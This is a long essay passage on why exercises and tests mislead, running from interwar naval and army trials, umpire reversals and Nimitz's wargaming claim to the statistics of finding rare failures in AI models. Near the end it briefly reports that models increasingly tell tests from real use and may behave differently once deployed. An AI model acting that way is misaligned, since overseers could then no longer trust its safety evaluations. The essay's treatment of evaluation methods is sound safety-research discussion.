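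The organisers could have used a moving target, since earlier in the same trials they had steered an old battleship, the *Iowa*, by radio at six knots. They could hardly have put a repair crew aboard a ship while aircraft bombed it, but the overnight flooding still suggested how much a damaged ship depends on its crew. McCue notes that nobody drew this lesson until the war. Mitchell had asked whether bombs could sink a battleship, and he could get the answer he wanted without considering the crew's role.

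### Tanks in Louisiana and the Carolinas

The US Army used its 1941 manoeuvres partly to test whether a small, mobile force with many tanks could defeat a larger traditional one. It did not have enough anti-tank guns, so some crews used a wooden beam instead, and umpires had to use a rulebook to decide what effect the gun would have had. McCue thinks the rules arguably made anti-tank weapons both too deadly and too hard to destroy. The rules also counted heavy machine guns as anti-tank weapons, although tank armour could by then stop their bullets.

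In the first Louisiana battle, anti-tank weapons blunted the armoured attacks and the traditional force won. The organiser, Lieutenant General Lesley McNair, believed strongly in such weapons and did not correct the rules before the Carolina battles. Instead, he weakened tanks further by letting infantry destroy them with hand grenades, even though an existing rule held that a tank neutralised all infantry within 100 yards. The traditional force won the first Carolina battle too.

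Germany had recently used tanks to break through one traditional army after another, yet the exercise seemed to show that ordinary infantry with enough anti-tank weapons could cope with armour. The rules were only partly responsible for this result. The traditional force also cheated, for example by starting early and using the public telephone system, and the tank commanders wasted their strength in piecemeal attacks. We don't know what the score would have been under fairer rules.

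Other lessons held up in the war. The army learned that tanks need infantry beside them, and that destroying bridges can decide a campaign. Even the finding about bridges depended on soldiers accepting the umpires' rulings. Dwight Eisenhower, then a colonel, described a corporal who marched his squad across a bridge that an umpire had just declared destroyed, and who said they were swimming when the umpire shouted at him.

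### Germany's wolf packs

Karl Dönitz, who took command of Germany's first new submarine flotilla in 1935, learned lessons that were largely true at the time. He expected Britain to gather its merchant ships into convoys escorted by warships. He planned to respond with "wolf packs" of a dozen or more submarines, spread out in a line across a convoy's expected route. The first to sight the convoy would report by radio, and headquarters would direct the others to a point ahead of it. They would attack together, if possible at night and on the surface, where the sonar of the day could not easily detect them.

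Dönitz tested the idea with some care. In 1937, about 20 submarines found a convoy in the Baltic and made a mock attack on it while he directed them by radio from a ship at Kiel. In a chart game in the winter of 1938–39, the opposing officer could send convoys anywhere in the Atlantic. In May 1939, submarines practised against an escorted convoy in the Atlantic itself. Dönitz concluded that he would need at least 300 operational submarines, and that an officer at sea would have to command each attack.

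McCue checks Dönitz's estimate of 300 submarines against what happened. Germany began the Atlantic campaign with slightly fewer than 60 ocean-going submarines. Through the end of 1941, they sank an average of about 167,000 tons of shipping a month, or roughly 2,800 tons per submarine. Dönitz thought that Germany had to sink about 667,000 tons a month to defeat Britain. At that rate per submarine, Germany would have needed about 240 submarines, which is close to his estimate.

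The calculation holds only while each submarine keeps sinking ships at the same rate, and the Allies later reduced that rate. They located submarines by taking bearings on their radio signals and reading their coded messages, and they fitted aircraft and escorts with radar that could find a surfaced submarine in the dark. In the trials as McCue describes them, Dönitz could use the radio freely because no opponent exploited his signals, and darkness reliably hid his submarines.

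Dönitz could not have included 1943 radar in a 1937 trial. But navies had taken bearings on enemy radio signals in the First World War, and the umpire of a chart game could have given the convoy's commander the position of every submarine that transmitted. Dönitz also underrated aircraft. As late as August 1942, he wrote in his war diary that an aircraft could no more eliminate a submarine than a crow could fight a mole. The American exercise of 1932 had correctly shown that aircraft were a danger to submarines, though it may have frightened American captains too much.

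### Umpires who bring ships back

A large exercise takes months to arrange. If an important ship "sinks" on the first morning, its crew and everyone due to work with it lose their training, so umpires have a good reason to revive it. But people may later remember the revised result and forget the original.

In Fleet Problem IX, the mock attack on the Panama Canal in 1929, the defending carrier *Lexington* ran into the attackers' battleships. Their guns would surely have sunk it, but the umpires ruled it only damaged and reduced its speed, to preserve the rest of the exercise. The next morning they declared it repaired. The attacking carrier, *Saratoga*, also stayed in the exercise after the umpires ruled that battleships, and then a submarine, had sunk it. It launched 13 more aircraft before *Lexington*'s aircraft "sank" it a third time.

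Anyone who looked only at which carriers were operating at the end would have underestimated the danger to carriers from gunfire. The navy's main conclusion, that a carrier could raid the canal by surprise, did not depend on the reversals. The *Saratoga* had launched its 70 aircraft before it met the battleships, and it would have been even safer with the *Lexington* gone.

The most famous reversal occurred in a Japanese game in May 1942, a month before Midway. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) repeats the popular version, in which several Japanese carriers sank in the game and the umpires cancelled the losses to avoid offending their superiors. The Japanese then lost the carriers in the real battle.

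Doane's more detailed account differs on who cancelled what. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki ran the game aboard the battleship *Yamato*. The American player sent bombers from Midway to attack the Japanese carriers, and an umpire rolled dice and ruled that they scored nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki overruled the umpire and cut the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* stayed sunk but reappeared in a later game about the next campaign.

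Doane gives two reasons to be wary of the story. The only witness who described it was Mitsuo Fuchida, who had led the attack on Pearl Harbor, and historians have caught him in several errors, including a false claim to have attended Japan's surrender. Ugaki's reversal may also have been correct, because the hits he overturned may have come from a lucky roll of the dice. The bombers in the game flew from land, and the real land-based B-17s missed with every bomb.

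Both points are fair, but the second excuses Ugaki less than it seems to. He could have reduced the number of hits and still asked what would happen if better-suited aircraft caught the carriers by surprise, as American dive-bombers did in June. If Fuchida's account is right, the failure was letting the ruling end the discussion. Fuchida also recalled that Ugaki often set aside the umpires' rulings and that every operation in the games went off without difficulty, which is more damning than the dice story.

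Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military experiment with 13,500 participants, involved a much larger and far better documented reversal. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) describes how Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general commanding the enemy "Red" side, struck first with missiles and explosive-laden speedboats, sinking 19 American ships in perhaps ten minutes. The control staff refloated them. Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), says that the staff finally counted four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, after working backwards from the number of ships the American side needed to carry on.

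General Buck Kernan, who was responsible for the experiment, defended it in a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Live ships had to use training lanes close to shore, and the software had moved the simulated fleet there too, much nearer to land than the navy would normally fight. The staff had switched off the simulated ships' defences because the defences kept attacking commercial traffic. The transport aircraft for a live landing were available for only 36 hours, so the exercise could not wait.

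These are good reasons to doubt that a real fleet would have lost 19 ships, but they do not make the American side's later victory better evidence. The summary of U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the experiment as the command's most extensive and realistic assessment so far. But in a passage that Zenko quotes from the full report, the command admitted that the staff had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted".

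An advisory panel later assessed the results in the Defense Science Board's *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003). It accepted that a small team of specialists had quickly turned one service's headquarters into an effective joint one, a finding that could be true whoever won the battle. It was less convinced by claims about new ways of defeating an enemy, and could not tell how far the experiment had tested an enemy's efforts to keep American forces out of the region.

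### Why artificial exercises still taught a great deal

The Fleet Problems support McCue's point that a very artificial exercise can still give the right answer. The officers who ran them knew little about what bombs do to large ships, and they often used one aircraft to represent a squadron. They still learned to keep fighters in the air over the fleet, to look for the enemy's carriers first, and to value attack over defence. McCue argues that these answers would have been the same under a wide range of assumptions. If carrier aircraft can strike from far beyond the range of guns, the side that finds the other first has a large advantage, whether it takes three bombs or ten to wreck a flight deck.

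Mitchell's question about the *Ostfriesland* was different because the answer depended on the details. So did the depth of a torpedo.

Telling the two situations apart requires what McCue calls a theory, an organised understanding of how the exercise relates to war. The German army had one when it tested armoured warfare in the 1920s with dummy tanks of wood and canvas mounted on cars and bicycles. When the dummies got stuck on rough ground, the officers built better dummies rather than concluding that real tanks would get stuck too. In another exercise, an officer on a motorcycle played a scout aircraft and rode freely through the enemy's lines. An umpire then removed from his report anything he could not have seen from the air. The same reasoning would have led someone to ask how a heavier head would affect the practice torpedo's depth.

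McCue's argument is persuasive, but it relies on hindsight. An officer in 1929 could not be sure which conclusions would survive better information. McCue also notes that a single aircraft standing in for a squadron is harder to spot, which helps the attacker. In Fleet Problem IX, one seaplane represented all the aircraft of the carrier *Langley*. The defenders at the Atlantic end of the canal took little notice of it until the pilot landed, "surrendered" and explained what he had supposedly bombed. Carrier warfare did turn out to favour the attacker, but some of the early evidence for this came from exercises that were biased in the attacker's favour.

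Even without good data, organisers can consider which results the distortions favour. In the early Fleet Problems, Black, the enemy side, tended to get the scarce new carriers. McCue suggests this may have been an advantage, because any bias towards the American side and any bias towards new weapons would then have worked against each other. In *Millennium Challenge*, the American side had the new weapons, so any such biases would have worked in the same direction. By Van Riper's count, it fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than the navy could have owned at the date of the scenario, even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

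## Was the kamikaze the only surprise, as Admiral Nimitz said?

The interwar games did not prepare the US Navy for the range of Japan's torpedoes, close night battles, or a submarine war on merchant ships. Yet on 10 October 1960, Admiral Chester Nimitz told an audience at the Naval War College that officers had fought the war with Japan in the college's game rooms so often, and in so many ways, that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze. If he was right, a long enough series of games can reveal nearly everything that matters.

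### From a lecture to a famous quotation

A recording of the lecture survives. Nimitz spoke for about 20 minutes and then took questions for about 40, according to the Naval War College Archives' catalogue entry, *Nimitz, Chester*. The questions covered the usefulness of wargaming, among other topics, so he may have made the remark in an unprepared answer.

Sources differ on the wording of Nimitz's remark. Hanley (2017), in *Planning for the Kamikazes*, prints a smooth sentence, supplied by a historian at the college, that ends with the kamikaze exception and the admission that "we had not visualized those". A 2026 essay from the Hoover Institution quotes a rougher version with a false start, as if transcribed from speech. That quotation stops before the kamikaze exception, which makes the claim sound even bolder.

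Jon Scott Logel, a historian in the college's wargaming department, said in the Hoover Institution webinar that the quotation was "really solidified as myth in 1962". By his account, the college and Nimitz, by then retired, exchanged letters to work out the wording people now know. If so, the quotation is weaker evidence about the college than an unprompted remark would be.

The archive's catalogue supports only part of this account. Naval War College Archives' *Chester W. Nimitz letter to Charles L. Melson, 1965 Sep 24* describes a letter in which Nimitz tells the college's president that he owes the college whatever success he had in strategy and tactics. It shows that he meant the compliment. But this letter was written three years after the one Logel described, and the catalogue's summary does not mention surprises or kamikazes. Logel said that the college's archivist could produce the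 1962 letters, but they have not been published, so the story rests on his word.

Later retellings loosened the claim. In a 2014 talk at the college, the historian Craig Symonds said the games had "anticipated at some level" every event Nimitz met except the kamikaze (U.S. Naval War College, *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*, 2014), but almost anything can count as anticipated at some level. The magazine Sea History (2020) is more sceptical and remarks that Nimitz was playing to his audience.

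### How far the claim is wrong

Hanley, a former navy analyst who wants the navy to play more games, calls the claim an overstatement. He also prints a list by Wayne Hughes, a retired navy captain, of other surprises. Hughes says the games did not predict the Solomon Islands campaign, or the advance on Japan along two routes at once, through New Guinea and the central Pacific. They also did not predict how large a fleet of supply ships the navy would need, or how inferior its forces would be, in both numbers and quality, for most of 1942. Hughes allows that Nimitz was thinking broadly and about his own command, but still calls the statement "grossly inaccurate".

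Friedman largely accepts Nimitz's claim. In the Hoover Institution webinar, he said that the kamikaze was the only thing the college had failed to predict, "as Nimitz said". But he had just named another failure, Japan's torpedoes, and he went on to describe a much larger one. In the games, the United States expected to fight Japan alone. Players did not consider that an attack on the Philippines might be part of a wider attempt to drive the European powers out of Asia, although "Asia for the Asians" was already a Japanese slogan. In December 1941, Japan attacked British and American territory within hours of each other, and the Dutch East Indies soon afterwards, which changed the war far more than the kamikaze did.

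A sociologist in the webinar's audience suggested a narrower reading of Nimitz, in which the games worked well while the Japanese behaved as professional officers and failed when the Japanese abandoned professional norms. This reading fits the kamikaze but not the long-range torpedo, which is the kind of weapon that professional officers with a smaller fleet would want.

The Hoover Institution essay rejects as a myth the slightly different story that the college won the Pacific war simply by doing its job well. It argues that navy leaders often ignored the games, and that the games had influence mainly through the students who played them. That could be true even if the games had foreseen a great deal, so the essay does not settle whether Nimitz was right about surprises.

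### What people remember having expected

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once its outcome is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in experiments published in 1975. In one, students in Israel read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage gave the background but not the result. Fischhoff asked the students to judge from the passage how likely each of four outcomes had been.

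Fischhoff told one group nothing about the result. He told each of the other four groups that a different outcome had occurred, so three of them received false information. The table shows the average probability students gave each outcome.

| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
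| Stalemate, no peace treaty | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace treaty | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Whichever outcome the students heard about, they rated it 15 to 23 percentage points more likely than the uninformed group did. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but they still showed the bias.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had given.

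Nimitz was in a similar position, but his delay was much longer. He left the college as a student in 1923 and spoke 15 years after the war. Frank McHugh, who plotted ships' moves in the college's games from 1934 and later became its gaming expert, raised a similar doubt in an oral history interview (McHugh, 1983, *History of the Naval War College*). He recalled that Nimitz liked gaming, but wondered what Nimitz would have said on the day he left the college.

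The experiments give a reason to discount Nimitz's claim, especially the words "absolutely nothing", but they do not show how much to discount it or that his memory was false. The students were reading about an unfamiliar war, whereas he had spent a year on the problem. The bias also did not make an unlikely outcome seem certain to them.

### One war and 318 games

Even someone who remembered the games perfectly could be misled, because there were so many of them. As with the repeated drills and the worn switch, if each of *n* independent games has a probability *q* of containing an event, the probability that at least one contains it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which rises with *n*.

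Suppose that each game had a 1 percent chance of including a carrier raid on a certain base. Across the 318 games that Vlahos lists, the probability that the raid appears at least once is 1 − 0.99³¹⁸, or about 96 percent. A historian who searched the files for such a raid would probably find one, even though 99 games in 100 left it out.

The 318 games include small tactical games that could not have contained most events of a long war. For the 127 campaign games against Japan, the probability of a chance match falls to 72 percent. These games were not independent, since the same staff ran many of them under the same rules. If all the games in each year had been identical, the 22 years would have produced only 22 different games, and the probability would be 20 percent. The true probability lies between these two figures. McHugh remembered staff members looking at plots of the previous year's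 game before the next one, and he imagined that they then changed things to try something different, which would make a chance match more likely.

Suppose the war contained 20 major developments, each with a 1 percent chance of appearing in each of 318 independent games. On average, the games would miss 0.8 of them. An admiral looking back could find something like all but about one of the developments in the files, even though no game had been a good guide to the war as a whole. The 20 and the 1 percent are invented, but the example shows that Nimitz's claim could be nearly true even if the games had little predictive value.

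Counting how often an event appeared in the games helps to tell foresight from luck. Night torpedo attacks were common, so the college deserves credit for expecting them, but it would deserve very little for a single raid in one game.

### Games that pointed the wrong way

The third source of exaggeration is that people forget the games that didn't resemble the war. In the Hoover Institution webinar, Friedman described a game from the year after the college's analysts had shown that the fleet could not survive a dash to Manila, when the navy had not yet settled on another plan. In this game, the Soviet Union would join the war if the American fleet reached its territory, so Blue, the American side, sailed north by way of the Aleutian Islands. Orange, the Japanese side, had submarines waiting off Pearl Harbor to see which way the fleet went, but they lost it. The Japanese commander then spent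 weeks looking for it with a line of cruisers that was too short. In the real war, the fleet made no such voyage, and the Soviet Union stayed out of the war with Japan until August 1945.

The navy also asked the college whether its heavy cruisers should carry torpedoes. The college advised against them because statistics from its games showed that most of the torpedoes were still on board when a cruiser sank. Japanese cruisers kept theirs and used them to great effect at Savo Island. The advice had some merit, because torpedoes on deck can blow up the ship that carries them. But the games gave torpedoes too short a range, which would have left cruisers with fewer chances to fire them, so the statistics probably made the weapon look less useful than it was.

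People who quote Nimitz rarely include stories like these. McHugh warned that his own recollections might favor the games that stood out, as memory tends to do. The written record is also incomplete. McHugh recalled a closet stacked with game histories, nearly all of which were later thrown away. Friedman found that some of the games on Vlahos's list no longer exist, while others are missing from Newport and survive only in the files of the navy's war planners. The planners had more reason to keep a game that bore on their plans than one that led to nothing, so the surviving games may look more relevant than the full set would.

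### Why a warning is not a forecast

Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian of intelligence, examined a similar problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). After the attack, investigators found a lot of information that seemed to point to it. Wohlstetter called this information "signals", and the irrelevant or misleading information around it "noise". Signals are easy to pick out once people know what happened, but beforehand they are compatible with several outcomes.

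In January 1941, for example, the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a rumour that Japan would make a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor if relations broke down. Naval intelligence forwarded this to the fleet, adding that it did not believe the rumour. In September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of ships in the harbour by area. In hindsight this looks like preparation for a bombing raid, but Tokyo was also asking about ships at other ports. On 27 November, Washington sent the fleet a war warning that listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets and did not mention Hawaii.

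The historian David Kahn later disputed Wohlstetter's explanation, arguing that American intelligence had too little good information, not too much, because no intercepted message said that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor. The two explanations call for different reforms, but if either is right, officers in 1941 could not have recognized the evidence of an attack as easily as investigators did afterwards.

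The Fleet Problems raise the same difficulty. They included mock attacks on the Panama Canal and on naval bases in California, which Japan's carriers never attacked, as well as the 1938 mock attack on Pearl Harbor that now looks prophetic. An officer reading the reports in 1941 would have learned that carriers could surprise any of these places. That warning justified patrols and better defences, but it was not a forecast, because the exercises did not show that Hawaii was a more likely target than the others or roughly when an attack might come.

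### Who thought of going island by island?

The games are not the only proposed source of the most important American idea of the Pacific war. In 1925, the British naval journalist Hector Bywater published *The Great Pacific War*, a novel written as the history of a future conflict. In it, Japan attacks without warning and takes Guam and the Philippines, and the United States fights its way back by seizing one group of islands after another. The American journalist William Honan later argued that the book had influenced planners on both sides.

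Parts of the novel are impressive, but it has the same problem as the games. In it, the Japanese start the war by blowing up a freighter in the Panama Canal, and a large gun battle between battleships near the island of Yap decides the outcome. Readers who remember the islands but not the freighter give Bywater too much credit.

The dates also weaken his claim. In 1921, four years before the novel, the US Marine officer Earl Ellis wrote a detailed plan for capturing bases in the Marshall and Caroline Islands. According to Edward Miller's *War Plan Orange* (1991), officers were arguing even before the First World War about whether to make a quick dash or advance gradually. Anyone who wanted to move a fleet from Hawaii towards Japan by stages had to look for bases on the islands in between, so several people could have reached the idea independently.

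Bywater's book may still have made the idea better known. Friedman said in the Hoover Institution webinar that he thought there was no publicity about island-hopping before the war, though he said he might be wrong. Bywater's novel was on public sale from 1925, which suggests there was some. But for years after the novel appeared, the official plan still sent the fleet straight to Manila.

The 1933 game is more likely to have changed the plan. Friedman said in the webinar that American codebreakers had already followed a Japanese exercise and discovered that Japan knew the American plan and had a very good answer to it. Even so, the navy did not change the plan until after the game.

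The game did, however, give the navy a reason to give up the dash. According to Friedman, the college began to play games about seizing islands only after that, and its president told the students that the idea was secret and tentative. The planners and the Marines therefore deserve most of the credit for the alternative, though the game helped persuade the navy to adopt it. Neither the planners nor the Marines foresaw the whole campaign, and the game did not reveal it.

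### What a fair test of foresight would need

A fair test of Nimitz's claim would include all the games, even the dull and inconclusive ones. Someone who had not read the game records would list the war's major developments, defining each one precisely enough that two readers could agree on whether a game contained it. For example, the list would say "a night torpedo attack that cripples several large ships" rather than "trouble at night."

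As a control similar to Fischhoff's false outcomes, the list could also include plausible events that never happened, such as a carrier attack on the Panama Canal or a Soviet alliance in the first year of the war. Readers would count how often each event appeared in the games. If the real events appeared no more often than the imaginary ones, the games covered many possibilities without showing which were likely. Comparing the games with what officers expected in ordinary staff papers would show whether the games had added anything.

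Such a count is becoming practical, because the Hoover Institution and the college have put a large amount of the interwar material online. According to Logel, the college's own analysis of the 1933 game did something similar, listing the routes, forces and losses from several years of games against Japan in one large table. A result that recurs across several games is much better evidence than a single game that happens to match. Games whose records are lost would still leave gaps, and all the games relied on similar rules, so even a recurring result could reflect a shared mistake.

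### Training judgment instead of predicting events

Defenders of the games can reply that this test measures the wrong thing, because the college was teaching officers to make decisions. McHugh held this view. He said a game did not mean that a war would go the same way, but it made players think about what an opponent might do and change their plans when something went wrong. A companion essay from the Hoover Institution adds that games taught officers who had specialised in one part of the fleet how the whole fleet fought together.

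On this view, a game can be useful even if nothing like it happens. The voyage to Soviet territory was worthless as a forecast, but it taught players how easily a fleet could disappear in the Pacific. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Saving Nimitz's Graybook*, Nimitz and his classmates also had to work out how to supply an advance across the ocean, which they found a nightmare. The games did not predict the supply fleet of 1944, but they gave the students some experience with the supply problem.

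Hanley thinks it is extremely difficult to predict who will win a battle using games, but argues that games have a good record of identifying the factors that decide battles and campaigns. In his view, the games helped Nimitz understand what was happening during the war and adjust his strategy. This claim is more modest than Nimitz's and fits the evidence better. An officer can be surprised by an event and still recover faster because he has practised thinking about similar ones.

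Nimitz said something close to this before Pearl Harbor, when hindsight could not have misled him. The Hoover Institution essay dates his talk at the college to 2 December 1941. Logel gives 5 December, but also places the talk five days before Pearl Harbor, which would be 2 December. In Logel's summary, which he prefers to the famous quotation, Nimitz told the graduates that their education had taught them to think about a problem in similar ways, so that they could act independently and still carry out a common plan.

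The evidence for this defence is thin too, because it comes mostly from people who played or ran the games. A comparison with officers who had not attended the college might help, but Hanley notes that 99 percent of the navy's admirals were graduates by the start of the war. The admirals who adapted quickly and those who were slow to learn off Guadalcanal had nearly all received the same training.

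## How rare can a failure be before testing cannot find it?

The Naval War College played 318 games in 22 years, while an AI developer can put ten thousand questions to a model in a day. Testing at that scale can expose rarer failures, but simple arithmetic still limits how rare a failure it is likely to find.

### The three-over-*n* bound

Suppose that a model fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and that testers run *n* independent tests without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with the hospital's worn switch. If *p* is large, a clean run is very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that *p* is small. To put a number on this, statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

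(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. A higher rate is possible but would produce a clean run less than one time in 20.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000 uses. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that bound allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need to run 300 million tests without a failure, which is equal to three days of public use.

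The calculation also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.

### What engineers concluded about aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago in civil aviation, where the rules called for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this limit as reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But the limit did not cover software faults. For those, the certification guidelines called for good practice and documentation, on the grounds that no available method could estimate such small probabilities with enough confidence.

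In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long a direct test would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight will run for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. That is about 1.1 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

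Fixing faults as they turn up does not remove this limit. Littlewood and Strigini report that when a command and control system was tested, the total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was about 70 times. Common faults appear early and get fixed. The remaining faults are rare, so each one takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

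They also consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After any period without a failure, this observer should give even odds that the system will run for as long again without failing. Even odds on a billion hours without a failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

Very reliable software exists. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year. Littlewood and Strigini argue that testing could not have shown such reliability in advance. A simple design, mathematical proofs and a developer's good record can all add confidence, but not enough. If a method has worked ten times out of ten and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that it will work next time, far below the certainty that aviation needs.

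Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument after two decades. Cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test set-up could be trusted. They also rejected the fixed limits that other writers had read into their work, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. The same is true of AI. A developer who can afford 10 million tests, and sees no failures in them, can lower the bound in the example from 30,000 failures a day to 30. That is more than good enough if each failure is a wrong train time, but not if it is a set of working instructions for a nerve agent.

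### When tests do not resemble real use

The bound holds only if the tests are a fair sample of what users will do. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

Suppose that 1 percent of real conversations are very long, that the tests include only short ones, and that the model fails in a tenth of the long ones. It will fail once in every 1,000 uses, or 100,000 times a day at 100 million uses a day. Ten million short tests without a failure would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 10 million, more than 3,000 times too low. As with the German anti-aircraft gun, more tests of the same kind would not help.

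Developers can bring tests closer to real use by replaying real conversations, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Even with about 700,000 real responses to check after a release, they could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 responses. That rate is nearly seven times 3/*n*, largely because they assumed their audit might miss a new kind of misbehaviour until it had appeared ten times.

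Attackers who search for rare failures will also find them far more often than the average failure rate suggests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a model may behave differently in real use even when the questions are the same.

### How many kinds of failure remain?

Testers usually find many failures and then want to know how much they have missed. The Good–Turing method estimates this from the number of failures that turned up only once.

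If testers have sorted 200 failures into kinds, and 30 of the failures are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 30/200, or 15 percent. This estimate comes from treating one of the 200, picked at random, as if it had come last. It would have been new if no other failure shared its kind, which is true of 30 of the 200.

If those 200 failures came from 10,000 tests, the model fails in 2 percent of uses, and about 15 percent of those failures will be of kinds that nobody has seen. That is about 3 in 1,000 uses, or 300,000 a day if the model is used 100 million times a day. The estimate does not show how many new kinds there are or how serious the failures are. It also depends on how testers sort failures, because using only a few broad kinds leaves few that appear only once and makes the estimate reassuringly low.

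A different estimate uses the overlap between two teams that search separately. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one team finds 40 failures and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40 percent. If the second team's finds are a fair sample of all the failures, the first team found 40 percent of them, and the total is 40/0.4 = 100. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so 42 remain unseen.

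This estimate is too low if the teams share a blind spot. If another 100 failures appear only in Swahili and both teams test only in English, the teams still find 40 and 30 failures, with 12 in common. The estimate stays at 100, but 142 failures are unseen.

Even a partial blind spot can make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 200 failures, 60 easy to find and 140 hard, and each of two teams finds half of the easy ones and one in 14 of the hard ones. Each team will find about 40, with about 16 in common, which suggests a total of about 100 (40 × 40 ÷ 16), half the actual number. Both teams tend to find the easy failures, so the overlap makes their searches look more thorough than they were.

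Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this pattern in people's mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. Two versions failing independently at that rate would fail together about once in two million inputs, but the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers never influence each other, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

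The estimate can also be too high. This happens when a developer tells one team to look for cases where the model helps with cyberattacks and the other to look for bad medical advice, because the teams will find few of the same failures. The estimate is a plausible minimum only when both teams have looked for the same kinds of failure.

### Forecasting from the worst test results

If a model answers a question safely 999 times in 1,000, a single test will probably miss the failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such small failure probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

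For each test question, the researchers measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. They convert each of the ten highest probabilities, *p*, to a score, −log(−log *p*). Plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions, these scores often lie close to a straight line. The researchers extend the line to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any question in a much larger set.

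Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. These chances are 1 in 10^6 and 1 in 10^4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on this scale means that the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 questions would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

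Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used the results from 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. In most experiments they calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers.

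The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (a 2026 paper on scoring such estimates) points out that the direction of the error matters, because a low estimate can hide a real failure, while a high one causes false alarms and unnecessary checks.

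The method fits its line to only ten scores, so a different set of test questions can give a noticeably different line. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, but going from 1,000 test questions to 100 million daily uses is a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but they did not check because doing so would take millions to billions of questions. They also drew the test and deployment questions from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users behave differently from testers.

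### What the 2026 follow-ups found

Some later work makes it possible to measure small probabilities with less computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without any tricks to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most predictable answer to each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them when it answered each request 10,000 times. Innocent rewording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a careful measurement for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

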